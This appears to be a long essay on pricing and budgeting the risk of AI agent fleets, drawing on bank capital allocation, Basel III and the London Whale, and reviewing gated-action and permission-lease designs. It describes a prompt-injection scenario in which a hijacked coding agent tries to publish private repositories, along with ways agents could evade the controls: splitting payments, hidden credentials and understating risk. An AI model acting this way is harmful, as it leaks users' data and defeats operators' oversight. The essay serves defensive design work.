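When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, A's charge goes up by 37% even though A behaves exactly as before. That is reasonable, since A now tends to have bad days when B does. Tasche also divides the total by the sum of the separate risks to measure how strongly units fail together. Here the ratio is 71% with no correlation, 87% at a correlation of 0.5 and 100% at a correlation of 1. It is hard to say how low the ratio needs to be.

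Under expected shortfall, an agent's share of the risk is its average loss on the *fleet's* worst days. An operator could simulate 1,000 days, pick the 50 with the largest total losses, and average each agent's losses over those 50. An agent that fails only during outages, when everything else is failing too, would get a much larger share than one that often makes small mistakes on quiet days.

This method also works in a hierarchy. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models (2014)* divides a bank's capital among business units, then among types of loss within each unit, and gets the same shares as dividing it directly. An operator could give each department a share to divide among its agents, as long as both base the shares on the fleet's worst days rather than the department's own.

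### Return on capital as an internal price

Once a bank has allocated capital to each unit, it can compare the units by their return on risk-adjusted capital, which is expected profit divided by allocated capital. Suppose A expects to earn 0.9 and B expects to earn 1.2, and their losses are uncorrelated. Both earn 30% on their separate risks of 3 and 4. A earns 50% on its Euler share and B earns 37.5% on its own, while the fleet as a whole earns 42%.

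The higher figure for A means that expanding A a little would raise the fleet's return. If A did 10% more work, and its profit and risk grew in proportion, the fleet's return would rise to 42.2%. The same expansion of B would lower it to 41.7%. As *Some properties of Euler capital allocation (2024)* recounts, Tasche proved that Euler allocation is the only method that always shows correctly whether expanding an agent would raise or lower the fleet's return. But this holds only for small changes. Once A has grown by a third, A, B and the fleet all have a return of 42.4%, and expanding A further would reduce the fleet's return.

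An operator could turn this into a price by requiring a minimum return, say 40%, so that each unit of capital costs 0.4. That charge plays the same role as a shadow price. But it works badly if the operator rewards agents for their *rate* of return. Agent A, earning 50%, would turn down extra work that earns 45% because it would lower A's average, even though the operator would gain from the work. Rewarding agents for profit minus the cost of capital avoids this problem.

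A harder problem is that A's charge depends on what B does. Tasche cites a criticism that Euler allocation doesn't suit large firms whose units manage their own risk, and a paper arguing that insurance companies don't need to allocate capital at all. A 2002 study by Yamai and Yoshiba also found that estimates of the shares are very volatile. In the simulation above, only 50 of the 1,000 days count, so a few unlucky days could change an agent's charge considerably.

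A unit can also lower its charge by making its risk *look* smaller, which may be easier than making it smaller.

### From banks' own models to one formula

Under the Basel II rules, agreed in 2004, a bank could calculate its operational-risk capital with its own model if its supervisor approved. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* required the model to cover losses over one year at the 99.9% level, roughly the loss a bank would exceed once in a thousand years. Banks needed only five years of their own loss data, and a five-year record has about a 0.5% chance of including such a year. They had to supplement it with other banks' losses, expert judgement about possible disasters, and assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The standard stated that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable where a business had few recorded losses and a small chance of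 very large ones.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing these models. It argued that their complexity and the wide range of modelling practices made banks' results hard to compare and eroded confidence in the capital figures. According to the bank lobby group AFME, regulators had also concluded that the capital was too low to cover actual losses, particularly penalties for misconduct after the financial crisis.

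The replacement, part of Basel III, took effect internationally in January 2023, although countries have adopted it at different times. It starts with a measure of the bank's size, based mostly on its income, and averages it over three years. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion by 12%, the next €29 billion by 15% and anything above that by 18%. For a bank of size €35 billion, this gives a business component of €5.37 billion. The rule then adjusts this figure for past losses:

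capital = business component × ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business component)^0.8)

The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. If the €35 billion bank loses €358 million a year, the two components are equal, the multiplier is 1, and the bank needs €5.37 billion of capital. If its losses are twice as high, the logarithm dampens the effect, so the multiplier rises only to 1.24 and the bank needs about €6.7 billion. With no losses, it still needs €2.9 billion.

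Banks and some academics objected. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, criticised the 2016 version as unstable, insensitive to risk and super-additive, meaning that a combination can need more capital than its parts. The final rule is still super-additive. Where the multiplier is fixed at 1, two banks of size €20 billion need €5.94 billion of capital between them, but €6.27 billion if they merge. A fleet charged in this way could lower its charge by splitting itself in two on paper. Charging large fleets more may still be justified if their agents share a cause of failure.

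*Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach (2016)*, by risk staff at banks including Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, argued that the proposed formula broke the link between what managers do and how much capital their bank needs. Both the 2016 proposal and the final rule count a bank's past losses, but under the final rule an improvement lowers the requirement only slowly. If the bank with doubled losses fixed the cause and immediately halved them, its capital requirement would fall by about €110 million in the first year and eventually by €1.3 billion. AFME complains that banks get no credit for the hedges they buy, although money they recover after a loss does reduce the losses that count.

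Banks had a financial interest in these arguments. *Basel III heralds 41% op risk jump for EU banks* reports an official estimate that the new rules would raise EU banks' requirement by 40.5% from its level at the end of 2020.

National supervisors may also ignore past losses by setting the multiplier to 1 for every bank. According to the industry association ORX, Australia leaves loss history out and Canada includes it. The Institute of Operational Risk objects that fixing the multiplier turns the rule into a tax that grows with the bank's size. The argument for fixing it is that old losses may be a poor guide to new ones, a doubt that one US regulator raised, according to *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?*.

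### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on trades made by its Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits. The office's London traders dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trades were so large that the press called the then unidentified trader the "London Whale". The most detailed official account is the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), although four key former employees declined to be interviewed for it.

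An attempt to reduce the bank's capital requirement helped cause the trouble. Regulators base this requirement on risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. In December 2011, senior executives told the office to reduce this total. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014) explain in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* that the traders also had to keep trading costs low and preserve the chance to profit from unexpected bankruptcies. The traders bought new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones, rather than selling risky positions, which would have been the usual solution. In three months the portfolio's face value tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion, and its risk-weighted assets rose.

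By mid-January the trades had pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for four days in a row. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million while the office waited for a new risk model. When the new model took effect a few days later, it cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million for the same positions. The bank left the office's own limit at $95 million, which gave the traders room to buy more. By 6 April, the office's value at risk was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one.

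The new model had serious faults. Its developer also ran it, typing data into spreadsheets by hand, and a calculation error probably halved the volatility it measured. The bank's reviewers had noticed some of the operational problems but approved the model anyway, relying on promised fixes that were never made. JPMorgan denied changing the model to let the traders take more risk, but Dimon told Congress that the change had allowed them to do so.

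The office had other warnings. It broke its risk limits and loss thresholds more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In February, a separate measure put the portfolio's possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, and a risk manager called the figure "garbage". The actual loss was close to that figure, though partly by coincidence, because the measure estimated the loss in a very bad year rather than the most likely one.

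Outside supervision didn't help much. The bank's main regulator received reports of the breaches but didn't follow up on them. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had planned two examinations of the office and carried out neither, though the inspector general could not determine whether they would have uncovered the weaknesses. The report also found that the losses never threatened the bank's solvency. JPMorgan still earned $21.3 billion that year. The capital worked as a buffer even though the limits failed to control the traders.

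### Lessons for a fleet of agents

The structure of the Basel III formula suits agents better than its numbers do. An operator could begin with a standard charge based on what an agent can touch, such as how much money it can pay out, and adjust the charge gradually as the agent builds a record. A new agent would get the standard charge, just as a bank with less than five years of good data can't normally use its losses to lower its requirement. An agent with a perfect record would still have some charge, because it may only have been lucky. Under Basel III, banks that keep poor loss records can't get a lower requirement either, and an operator could similarly refuse to lower the charge for teams whose agents don't log their actions properly.

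Ten years of history would be useless for agents, whose underlying models may change every few months. Agents that act more often can build a new record faster. To be 95% confident that an action goes wrong less than once in 10,000 times, an operator needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day could reach that number in a month, but one that deletes a database once a week would need more than 570 years. Unlike banks, operators can run an agent thousands of times in a test environment, but the tests help only if the agent behaves the same way in real work.

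Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem. A thousand copies of an agent that all pass the same test aren't a thousand independent trials. Correlations measured on ordinary days will look low if the common trigger hasn't happened yet, so an operator might hold 5 units of capital for A and B when it needs 7. Under Basel II, banks had to add their separate risks together unless they could justify a lower correlation to their supervisor, and they also had to consider what several simultaneous losses would cost. An operator whose agents all use the same model should probably start from 7 units.

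The London Whale is mostly a warning about changing how risk is measured. If the bank had halved the office's limit to $47.5 million when the new model halved its measured risk, the breach would have stayed visible. A recommended cut to $70 million, which the bank didn't make, would still have ended the breach. Keeping the limit at $95 million would have been correct if the old model really did overstate the risk, but someone independent of the traders needed to establish that first. When an operator changes how it estimates agents' risk, it should run the old and new estimates side by side for a while, and the team that wants more room shouldn't be the one that approves the change.

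An operator also has to choose between a crude formula and a detailed model. I don't expect one method to serve both purposes of a risk budget.

The simple formula is better for setting the fleet's total limit, because teams can't easily argue its result down. Euler allocation is better for dividing that limit among agents, where an error misallocates some of the budget but doesn't increase the total.

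## How is the price of one action or one permission set?

Once an operator has divided its risk budget among its agents, it still has to decide how much of that budget one action should use. The Actuarial Action Interface, a 2026 design, charges an agent for each risky action it takes. Elastic least privilege, also from 2026, charges an agent for every minute in which it could take such actions, even if it takes none.

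### The risk of acting minus the risk of holding back

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes the Actuarial Action Interface, a gate that prices actions much as an insurer prices policies. Agents hold no credentials. They propose actions to the gate, which calculates a charge for each one and carries out the action only if enough of the budget remains.

The charge depends on what would happen if the agent took the safe default instead. In a companion paper, Chen defines it as

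charge = ρ(loss from acting) − ρ(loss from the safe default)

where ρ is a measure of risk. If the result is negative, the charge is zero. This comparison matters when refusing to act can also do harm, as with the hospital's booking system. Suppose restarting it carries a risk of 40 units, and leaving it broken carries a risk of 100. The restart is then free, so the gate would allow it even if the agent had used up its budget. The agent doesn't gain 60 units by restarting the system, which stops it from building up credit for riskier actions.

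The operator has to fix the safe default in advance. Otherwise it could pick a dangerous alternative, such as leaving every customer's data exposed, to make the proposed action look less risky by comparison.

For ρ, Chen mainly uses the entropic risk measure:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln(E[e^(γL)])

Here L is the loss, E is the average over everything that might happen, and a larger γ means more caution. With γ = 0.001 and a safe default that loses nothing, the charges for three invented actions would be:

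| Possible loss | Probability | Expected loss | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | $10 | $17 |
| $2,000 | 1% | $20 | $62 |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | $10 | $3,137 |

Unlike expected shortfall, this measure doesn't reverse its ranking of two plans as time passes. But it isn't coherent, because doubling a loss can more than triple the charge. The charge is also very sensitive to γ. Making γ ten times smaller would reduce it from $3,137 to about $17. The operator has to choose γ, and that choice can affect the charge more than any evidence about how often the agent fails.

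The gate can only estimate the charge, so it adds a margin for error. Chen sets the margin with conformal prediction, a statistical method based on how far earlier estimates fell short.

### Seven classes of action

Chen sorts actions into seven classes by what they do, regardless of the tool's name. Actions in three of the classes are free. For the other four, the class determines what the gate does when the budget can't cover an action.

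| Class | Example | If the budget is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up an order | No charge |
| Additive write | Add an internal note | No charge |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a set limit | No charge |
| Modifying write | Change a customer's address | Record the change without making it |
| Destructive | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the limit | Draft it for a person to approve |
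| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass the request to a person |

An action that fits two classes goes into the one that is harder to undo. A bank transfer that also notifies the supplier counts as an external commitment, because the operator alone can't cancel an obligation to an outsider. The limit for small payments stays the same however much budget remains, so a generous budget can't make a large refund free.

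The free classes are the weakest part of the scheme. Adding a row is free whether it goes in an order log, where it is harmless, or in a list of administrators, where it gives someone control of the system. An agent could also split a large refund into free coupons unless the gate adds up payments to the same customer. Reading is also free, even when the agent reads medical records. Chen counts reads separately and leaves the pricing of privacy to future work.

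### Quote, bind and commit

The gate handles each proposal in three steps. To *quote* a charge, it works out exactly what the agent is proposing, finds the safe default and estimates the risk. This step changes nothing outside the gate and uses none of the budget. If the proposal is too garbled to interpret, the gate lists up to five plausible readings and records the highest charge among them, so an agent can't look safer by being vague.

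To *bind* the action, the gate deducts the charge from the budget and then issues a token that permits only that action. When agents share a budget, the deduction has to come before the token. If 100 units remain and two agents each propose an action that uses 70, each action fits within the budget until the gate deducts the units for the other.

To *commit* the action, the gate checks that nothing relevant has changed and then carries it out. Suppose it quotes a low charge for deleting a table that nobody uses, and another team starts using the table a minute later. The token is now invalid, and the gate has to quote a new charge or take the safe default.

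The agent doesn't get the charge back if nothing goes wrong. Chen's gate records the difference between charges and actual losses. This record could help an operator set better charges later, but the current version doesn't adjust charges automatically.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose each charge covers the loss from its action with probability at least 1 − αᵢ, and the αᵢ for all the actions add up to no more than α. By Boole's inequality, which Ono and Williams also used for their vehicles,

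Pr(total losses never exceed total charges) ≥ 1 − α

"Losses" here means losses beyond those of the safe default. The gate always keeps total charges within the budget, so these extra losses also stay within it with at least that probability.

For the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence over 100 actions, with the 5% divided equally among them, each charge must cover its loss 99.95% of the time. Conformal prediction needs at least 1,999 comparable past cases to set such a charge without further assumptions. For 10,000 actions, it needs 199,999. The past cases must also resemble the future ones, and they may not if agents change their behaviour in response to the charges. Chen suggests adaptive methods for handling such changes but hadn't yet tested whether the charges cover losses as often as the guarantee requires.

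Like value at risk, a valid guarantee can fail to cover the worst harms. Suppose an action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 million. An operator could charge nothing for it and still meet the guarantee's conditions, because a charge of zero covers the loss 99.99% of the time, more than the required 99.95%.

The entropic formula *would* produce a large charge for this action if someone had estimated its probability correctly. Chen's companion paper proves that, under this formula, if the gate's estimates are high enough with a stated probability, then with the same probability the correct charges for everything the gate allows add up to no more than the budget. The guarantee accounts for rare disasters, but only those in the model.

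Chen doesn't claim that charges make agents safer overall. An agent that avoids an expensive action might choose a cheaper one that leads to a worse result later. If there is no safer way to do the task, the agent may stop working.

### Replaying agents under different budgets

Chen tested the gate in four environments by recording what agents proposed and replaying the same proposals under different budgets, so any difference in the results came from the gate rather than from chance variation in the agents' behaviour. But the recorded agents couldn't respond to a refusal, for example by looking for a safer method.

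In the largest test, three models attempted four database maintenance tasks 30 times each. This produced 360 trajectories, or recorded sequences of actions, each with its own budget.

| Budget | Mean loss | Trajectories with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53.3% |

Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, quadrupled the mean loss. Deleting a table used about 6,400 units, so only the larger budget allowed a deletion. According to Chen, the loss at 6,500 matches the loss without a gate. The three models' separate averages imply a somewhat higher loss without a gate, about $1,075, but the gate still prevented little of the damage at 6,500.

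For a single large risk, then, the budget worked like a binary permission set by a number chosen for other reasons. An operator that raised the budget from 6,250 to 6,500 units to allow a few more edits would also have allowed agents to delete tables. The problem is worse when agents share a budget, since a shared budget of 64,000 units could cover ten deletions. Blocking any single action that uses more than a set number of units would fix this. With that limit at 6,000, agents could not delete tables, whatever their budget, but they could still change rows, which used about 5,750 units.

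In a live test with three models, Chen set the loss from wrongly deleting a table at $1,350 and the loss from wrongly removing stale rows at $700. The charge for deleting the table was only about 11% higher than the charge for removing the rows, and each charge was several times the corresponding loss. The margin for error may account for most of both charges. Large margins make the guarantee easier to meet, but here they also left little difference between the charges for a recoverable mistake and a permanent one.

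Budgets look better in the refund test, which simulated five customer-service requests and counted losses from both paying out wrongly and refusing legitimate requests. "Authority released" is the share of proposed actions that the gate allowed, with more consequential actions weighted more heavily.

| Rule | Authority released | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed limit on each action | 75% | $287 |
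| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |

The budget of 700 released slightly more authority than the fixed limit, with about half the loss. This is the kind of advantage over permissions that supporters of risk pricing hope for, but five invented requests are very little evidence. Refusals also seem to cost little in the simulation, because a gate that blocked 80% of the authority lost only $13. If refusing a legitimate customer cost more, the best budget would be larger.

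The other two environments used public recordings of an AI agent serving retail and airline customers, with 30 conversations each. Chen had no record of losses in those conversations, so used a stand-in calculated from the charges. These replays can show which actions a budget allows, but not whether the charges are right.

### The 22-fold spread

To compare the environments, Chen calculated the budget needed to release half the authority in each.

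| Environment | Budget to release half | Mean budget to release everything | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 289 | 520 | 0.56 |
| Retail | 576 | 400 | 1.44 |
| Airline | 1,014 | 1,032 | 0.98 |
| Database | 6,457 | 9,602 | 0.67 |

The database needed a budget 22 times as large as the refunds did. Chen is inconsistent about the database figure, at one point putting it above 8,000, the largest budget tested. But the gate released 55% of the authority at 8,000, so 6,457 is more plausible.

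Chen interprets the spread as a sign that environments with less reversible actions need more capital. The order fits that explanation, but the size of the spread depends heavily on the losses that Chen assigned. If every charge in the database test had been a tenth as large, the database would have needed about 646 units, less than the airline. When each figure is divided by the average budget needed to release everything, the spread shrinks from 22-fold to less than threefold. (The retail ratio is above 1 probably because needs varied so much, with the most demanding conversation requiring 1,360 units.)

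One standard budget wouldn't suit every kind of work. A budget of 1,000 would have allowed everything in the refund test and nothing that carried a charge in the database test. To set the right budget for either kind of work, an operator would have to replace the tests' constructed losses with its own.

### Charging for access by the minute

Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege charges for access because an attacker who hijacks an agent can use whatever access the agent holds at that moment. The agent always holds a small *baseline* of permissions at no charge and can acquire more from an *envelope* that its owner approved in advance. The *ceiling* covers combinations of permissions as well as single ones.

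The most important combination is exposure to text from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. An agent with all three is open to the kind of attack that exposed a user's private code on GitHub. An agent may have any two, but never all three. Giving up one of them doesn't let the agent take the third, because an agent that has read a secret still has it in its working memory. The restriction lasts until the session ends and the system discards that memory.

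Each extra permission comes as a *lease*, which expires automatically. In the suggested settings, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write has a weight of 3, and permission to administer has a weight of 9. The maximum lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so an agent can hold read access for an hour and write access for 20 minutes. While it holds extra permissions, it pays

cost per minute = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

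where *w* is each permission's weight. The multiplier *s* grows as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

*s* = 1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)

*s* is 1.5 for a request with one of the three parts and 3 for a request with two. It would be infinite with all three, but the ceiling blocks such requests before the system calculates any cost.

The factor *h* makes repeated requests more expensive. It starts at 1, and each earlier request adds at most 0.25 to it, with that addition halving every 30 minutes. A burst of requests therefore becomes expensive quickly, whether it comes from an attack or from an agent retrying a failed step.

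The agent pays from a budget that refills at 5 units a minute, up to 600. It can acquire a new permission only if the budget could cover the resulting cost for ten minutes without a refill. When the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its extra permissions. When the agent can't afford a request, the system asks the owner, who can approve a top-up for that task alone.

This design also guarantees that, over any period, an agent's use of extra permissions can't exceed its starting budget plus refills and top-ups. This use is the sum of each permission's weight times the minutes the agent holds it. An agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 900 weighted minutes in an hour without a top-up. The agent can slightly exceed its limit if revoking a permission takes time. The guarantee holds however the agent behaves, but only if every credential it can use goes through the system.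 A forgotten password stored inside a tool would let the agent bypass the limit.

### A coding agent with and without an attacker

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a coding agent whose user has 48 private repositories and works on two public ones. They produced the example with a short simulation, using settings chosen to make the design's behaviour visible. It isn't an experiment and doesn't show how real agents would respond to the costs.

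In the first task, the agent fixes a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute because the agent can already see comments from strangers. Adding write access would raise the total weight from 1 to 4 and the multiplier from 1.5 to 3, bringing the cost to 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then requests write access. Because this is a repeated request, the cost rises to 14 units a minute instead. The agent finishes six minutes later and gives up both permissions, having used 93 units in total.

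Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240 units. Much of the saving comes from returning access on time, since returning both after 12 minutes would have used 144 units, or 96 fewer. Delaying the request for write access saves another 51, which brings the total down to 93.

In the second task, the agent is summarising public comments when it reads a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It starts requesting access to one private repository a minute. By the eighth, it pays 49.3 units a minute and can't afford the ninth. The system combines that request with the 21 that follow and asks the owner for a single decision about 22 private repositories, which would look very odd for an agent summarising public comments. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request, and the agent loses access to all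 eight repositories.

The agent also tries twice to publish the code, and the ceiling blocks both attempts. The second comes after the agent has lost access to the repositories, but it fails because the session still counts as exposed to private data.

The ceiling stopped the leak. The budget only limited the agent to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is plenty of time to copy them. If someone had wrongly labelled the publishing tool as internal, the ceiling would have let the agent publish all eight. The ceiling also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project. To allow that, the owner must approve an exception or use a trusted process to clean the code first.

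Parkinson and colleagues' costs rank permissions by how much resistance an agent should meet. They say the costs aren't estimates of loss, and the guarantee holds for any positive weights. This makes the scheme much easier to start using than Chen's. But an operator can't compare a cost of 49.3 units a minute with the value of a task in dollars, and so can't use the budget to judge whether a risk is worth taking.

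The two designs catch different problems. In Chen's scheme, an agent can read all 48 private repositories without using any of its risk budget. In elastic least privilege, an agent that gains write access, deletes important files and returns the access a minute later is charged for only one minute. An operator could use both, with access charges to limit what a hijacked agent can reach and action charges to limit what it does. The operator would need separate budgets, because there is no natural way to convert minutes of access into dollars of expected loss.

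### Where loss estimates come from

An operator that charges for actions needs to estimate how much loss each one might cause. Chen lists three sources for this estimate: a simulator in which the agent can act safely, a model of how actions cause losses, and logs of past behaviour. With a simulator, the operator can directly compare an action with its safe default, but the simulator includes only the consequences its designers thought of. Logs record real work, but they rarely show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

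Most current estimates begin with categories chosen by experts. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores each action's irreversibility from 0 to 1. Reading scores 0, changing a file with a saved history scores 0.1, sending an email scores 0.8, and permanent deletion scores 1. The paper multiplies this score by a weighted sum of four other ratings: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task the action happens, and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused the loss. A read-only action therefore gets a total of zero, whatever its other ratings.

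A formula then turns the scores for a whole trace, the record of what an agent did during a task, into a probability of failure. In one example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live customer database without a trial run. Eight of its ten steps score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the database change scores 0.621. The formula gives a 22.1% chance of failure, so with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. An insurer's premium would be higher, at $12,324, mostly because it adds 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

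The exact figures are more precise than the available evidence justifies. No insurer has a large record of settled claims for losses caused by AI agents, so Xu and colleagues based their loss sizes on scenarios and checked the scale against 31 public cases. Those cases range from an $812 dispute over an airline chatbot's advice to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a healthcare payments company. Public cases are a skewed sample because small, ordinary losses rarely make the news. They also can't be used to estimate how often losses happen, because nobody counts the tasks that went well.

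An expert reviewed 300 of the traces and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. The expert saw the suggested labels first and may have been inclined to agree with them, which weakens this evidence. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The review didn't test whether the dollar amounts were right.

The scores contain some information about real agents. Xu and colleagues tested them on 5,000 recorded coding tasks. Given one failed and one successful task, the scores ranked the failed one as riskier 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 67.6% for a neural network trained on the same records. But an agent can fail to fix a bug without causing a loss. In customer service, failed tasks sometimes scored as less risky than successful ones, because agents that took few risky actions failed when company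 policy stopped them from helping.

Even rough estimates can improve on a fixed list of dangerous tools. On 1,000 coding traces, Xu and colleagues compared such a list with a rule that called for review only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. The cost-based rule sent fewer tasks to review (18.8%, against 25.7% for the list) and left a smaller average loss in the worst 5% of cases ($3,069, against $5,018). However, the comparison is biased towards the cost-based rule, because the same scoring rules generated the losses and chose which tasks to review.

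### What an insurer would need to know

If insurers sold cover for agents' mistakes, their claims records could eventually replace these scenarios. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such cover. When an agent needs a customer's money to do a job, an underwriter estimates the risk, charges the customer a premium, and may ask the agent's provider to put up collateral. If the job fails in a way the policy covers, the customer gets the money back, first from any collateral and then from the underwriter.

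Their premium is

premium = estimated chance of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + λ)

where λ is an extra charge for costs, profit and bad luck. Their tests used 5,000 simulated jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, a figure they chose rather than measured. When the underwriter knew every job's true risk and set λ to zero, it ended with a loss of 1,412. A premium equal to the expected loss breaks even on average, so it leaves nothing to cover a run of bad luck. With λ at 10%, the underwriter finished 3,419 ahead.

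Wrong estimates did far more damage. When the underwriter failed to recognise any risky jobs, it lost 67,483, and the share of customers buying cover rose from 44.6% to 82% because the cover was so cheap. A risk budget could have the same problem. If the charge for deletions is too low, agents will use more of their budget on them, and the operator may take the heavy use as a sign that deletions are valuable.

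Hua and colleagues conclude that estimating risk is harder than designing the payment system. They also point out that some harms, such as defamation, loss of privacy and psychological distress, have no agreed monetary value. Claims records won't solve that problem, because an insurer records what it paid under the contract, which may be much less than the harm.

### Rare harms with no loss history

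Operators have the least data on the worst actions. An operator may have no record of an agent permanently deleting its customer database, and waiting for one before setting a price would defeat the purpose of charging one.

The operator may be able to estimate the probability of each part of such a disaster separately. Xu and colleagues suggest updating estimates with near misses, such as a wrongly deleted table that someone restored from a backup. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, and one in 200 attempts to restore a backup fails. If the two are independent, one deletion in 200,000 causes a permanent loss. The operator can measure both rates in a reasonable time, although it could never observe enough permanent losses to measure their rate directly. But if the mistake that makes an agent delete the table also makes it delete the backup, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

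Chen's companion paper handles this kind of doubt by calculating the charge under several plausible models and using the highest. If a permanent loss would cost $1 million and the operator charges the expected loss, the charge per deletion is $5 under the independent model and $1,000 under the other, so the operator charges $1,000. This rule prevents the operator from choosing the most convenient model. It doesn't cover a harm that all the models omit, and one very pessimistic model can make an action unaffordable.

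I think the range of charges is more useful than the highest one. Under both models, a deletion is worthwhile if it's worth $5,000 to the operator and not if it's worth $2. At $300, the answer depends on which model is right, and neither the operator nor a person asked to decide has the data to settle that. It's better, again, to require a backup first, with the gate itself making and testing a copy that the agent can't delete. The main loss is then the cost of restoring the data, which the operator can measure.

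## Can one budget contain a whole fleet, and the agents it creates?

One budget can limit the total charges of a fleet, including agents that other agents create, if every charge goes through the same accounts. It limits actual losses less reliably, because a common trigger can make many agents act at once and make each action more harmful than assumed when its charge was set. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and mathematical models, with only a little from working fleets.

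### Reserving risk at three levels

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call their scheme an irreversibility budget. The charge for an action is its value at risk, which here means the loss, after any recovery, that the action should exceed only 5% of the time. Suppose an agent orders $20,000 of parts, and the operator can usually recover three-quarters of the money by cancelling or reselling the order. The average loss is $5,000. But recovery varies, and under the assumptions in their simulation, one such order in 20 loses more than $10,400, so the gate charges that amount.

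The gate keeps separate accounts for the agent, its workflow (the group of agents working on one job) and the operator. Before an action runs, the gate checks that all three accounts can cover the charge, then reserves the amount in all three at once. If any account falls short, the gate refuses the action and reserves nothing. For example, if the operator has only $9,000 left, the agent can't place the $20,000 order, even if the agent has $30,000 left and its workflow has $80,000. After the action finishes, the gate confirms the charge. If someone cancels the action first, the gate releases the reservation.

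The gate determines each action's type from the tool and the form of the request, not from the agent's description, so a hijacked agent can't get a lower charge by describing a final transfer as refundable. If an action could belong to several types, the gate applies the highest charge among them. A person can approve an action that the budget can't cover, but its charge goes to a separate account for exceptions, so approvals don't raise the limit unnoticed.

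The accounting is fast. Reserving and confirming a charge took about 2.6 millionths of a second in a test on one computer. A real system would be slower because it would have to save every entry and keep several computers in agreement.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already used the name "irreversibility budget" for a simpler scheme for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, and an agent that uses up its budget pauses until a commander authorises it to continue. In one example, eight surveillance drones have 5 units each, but the whole formation has only 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so any one drone can be unusually active, but not all eight at once. An operator could set its agents' limits in the same way, as long as the gate also enforces the shared limit.

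### Fifty purchasing agents and a price spike

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 agents that each buy supplies for one product line. Each agent can spend up to $50,000 per order, and there is a limit on how often it can order. The operator will accept $250,000 of residual losses in a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps. Normally, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase at each step. A price alert raises that chance to 5% for 50 steps. On average, the fleet proposes 125 purchases during those 50 steps and about 24 during the rest of the day.

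The researchers ran this 300 times with only the separate checks on each agent, and 300 times with a shared budget of $250,000 as well. They also varied the size of the fleet:

| Agents | Average loss with separate checks | Average loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 (2.4 times the tolerance) | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million (9.7 times) | About $120,000 |
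| 1,000 | $12 million (48 times) | About $120,000 |

With 50 agents, the separate checks approved every purchase and the fleet exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, but it never did so with the shared budget. The 48-fold figure depends on keeping the tolerance at $250,000 while the fleet grows. Twenty times as many agents lose about twenty times as much. A company with a thousand purchasing agents might well accept larger losses, but it would still have to revise every agent's limit whenever it added agents.

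Under the shared budget, the fleet's losses reached only 0.48 of its tolerance because the charges were cautious. Each purchase used up budget equal to 52% of its price but lost only 25% on average, so spending the full $250,000 budget meant about $120,000 of actual losses. An operator could raise the budget to use some of this slack, but a budget of twice the tolerance led to overspending in 33% of runs.

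A circuit breaker, which stops the fleet once observed losses equal the tolerance, did worse than the shared budget. Losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker detected them instantly, and 2.2 times when it detected them 50 steps late. Google's error budgets have the same weakness, because they count a failure only after it happens.

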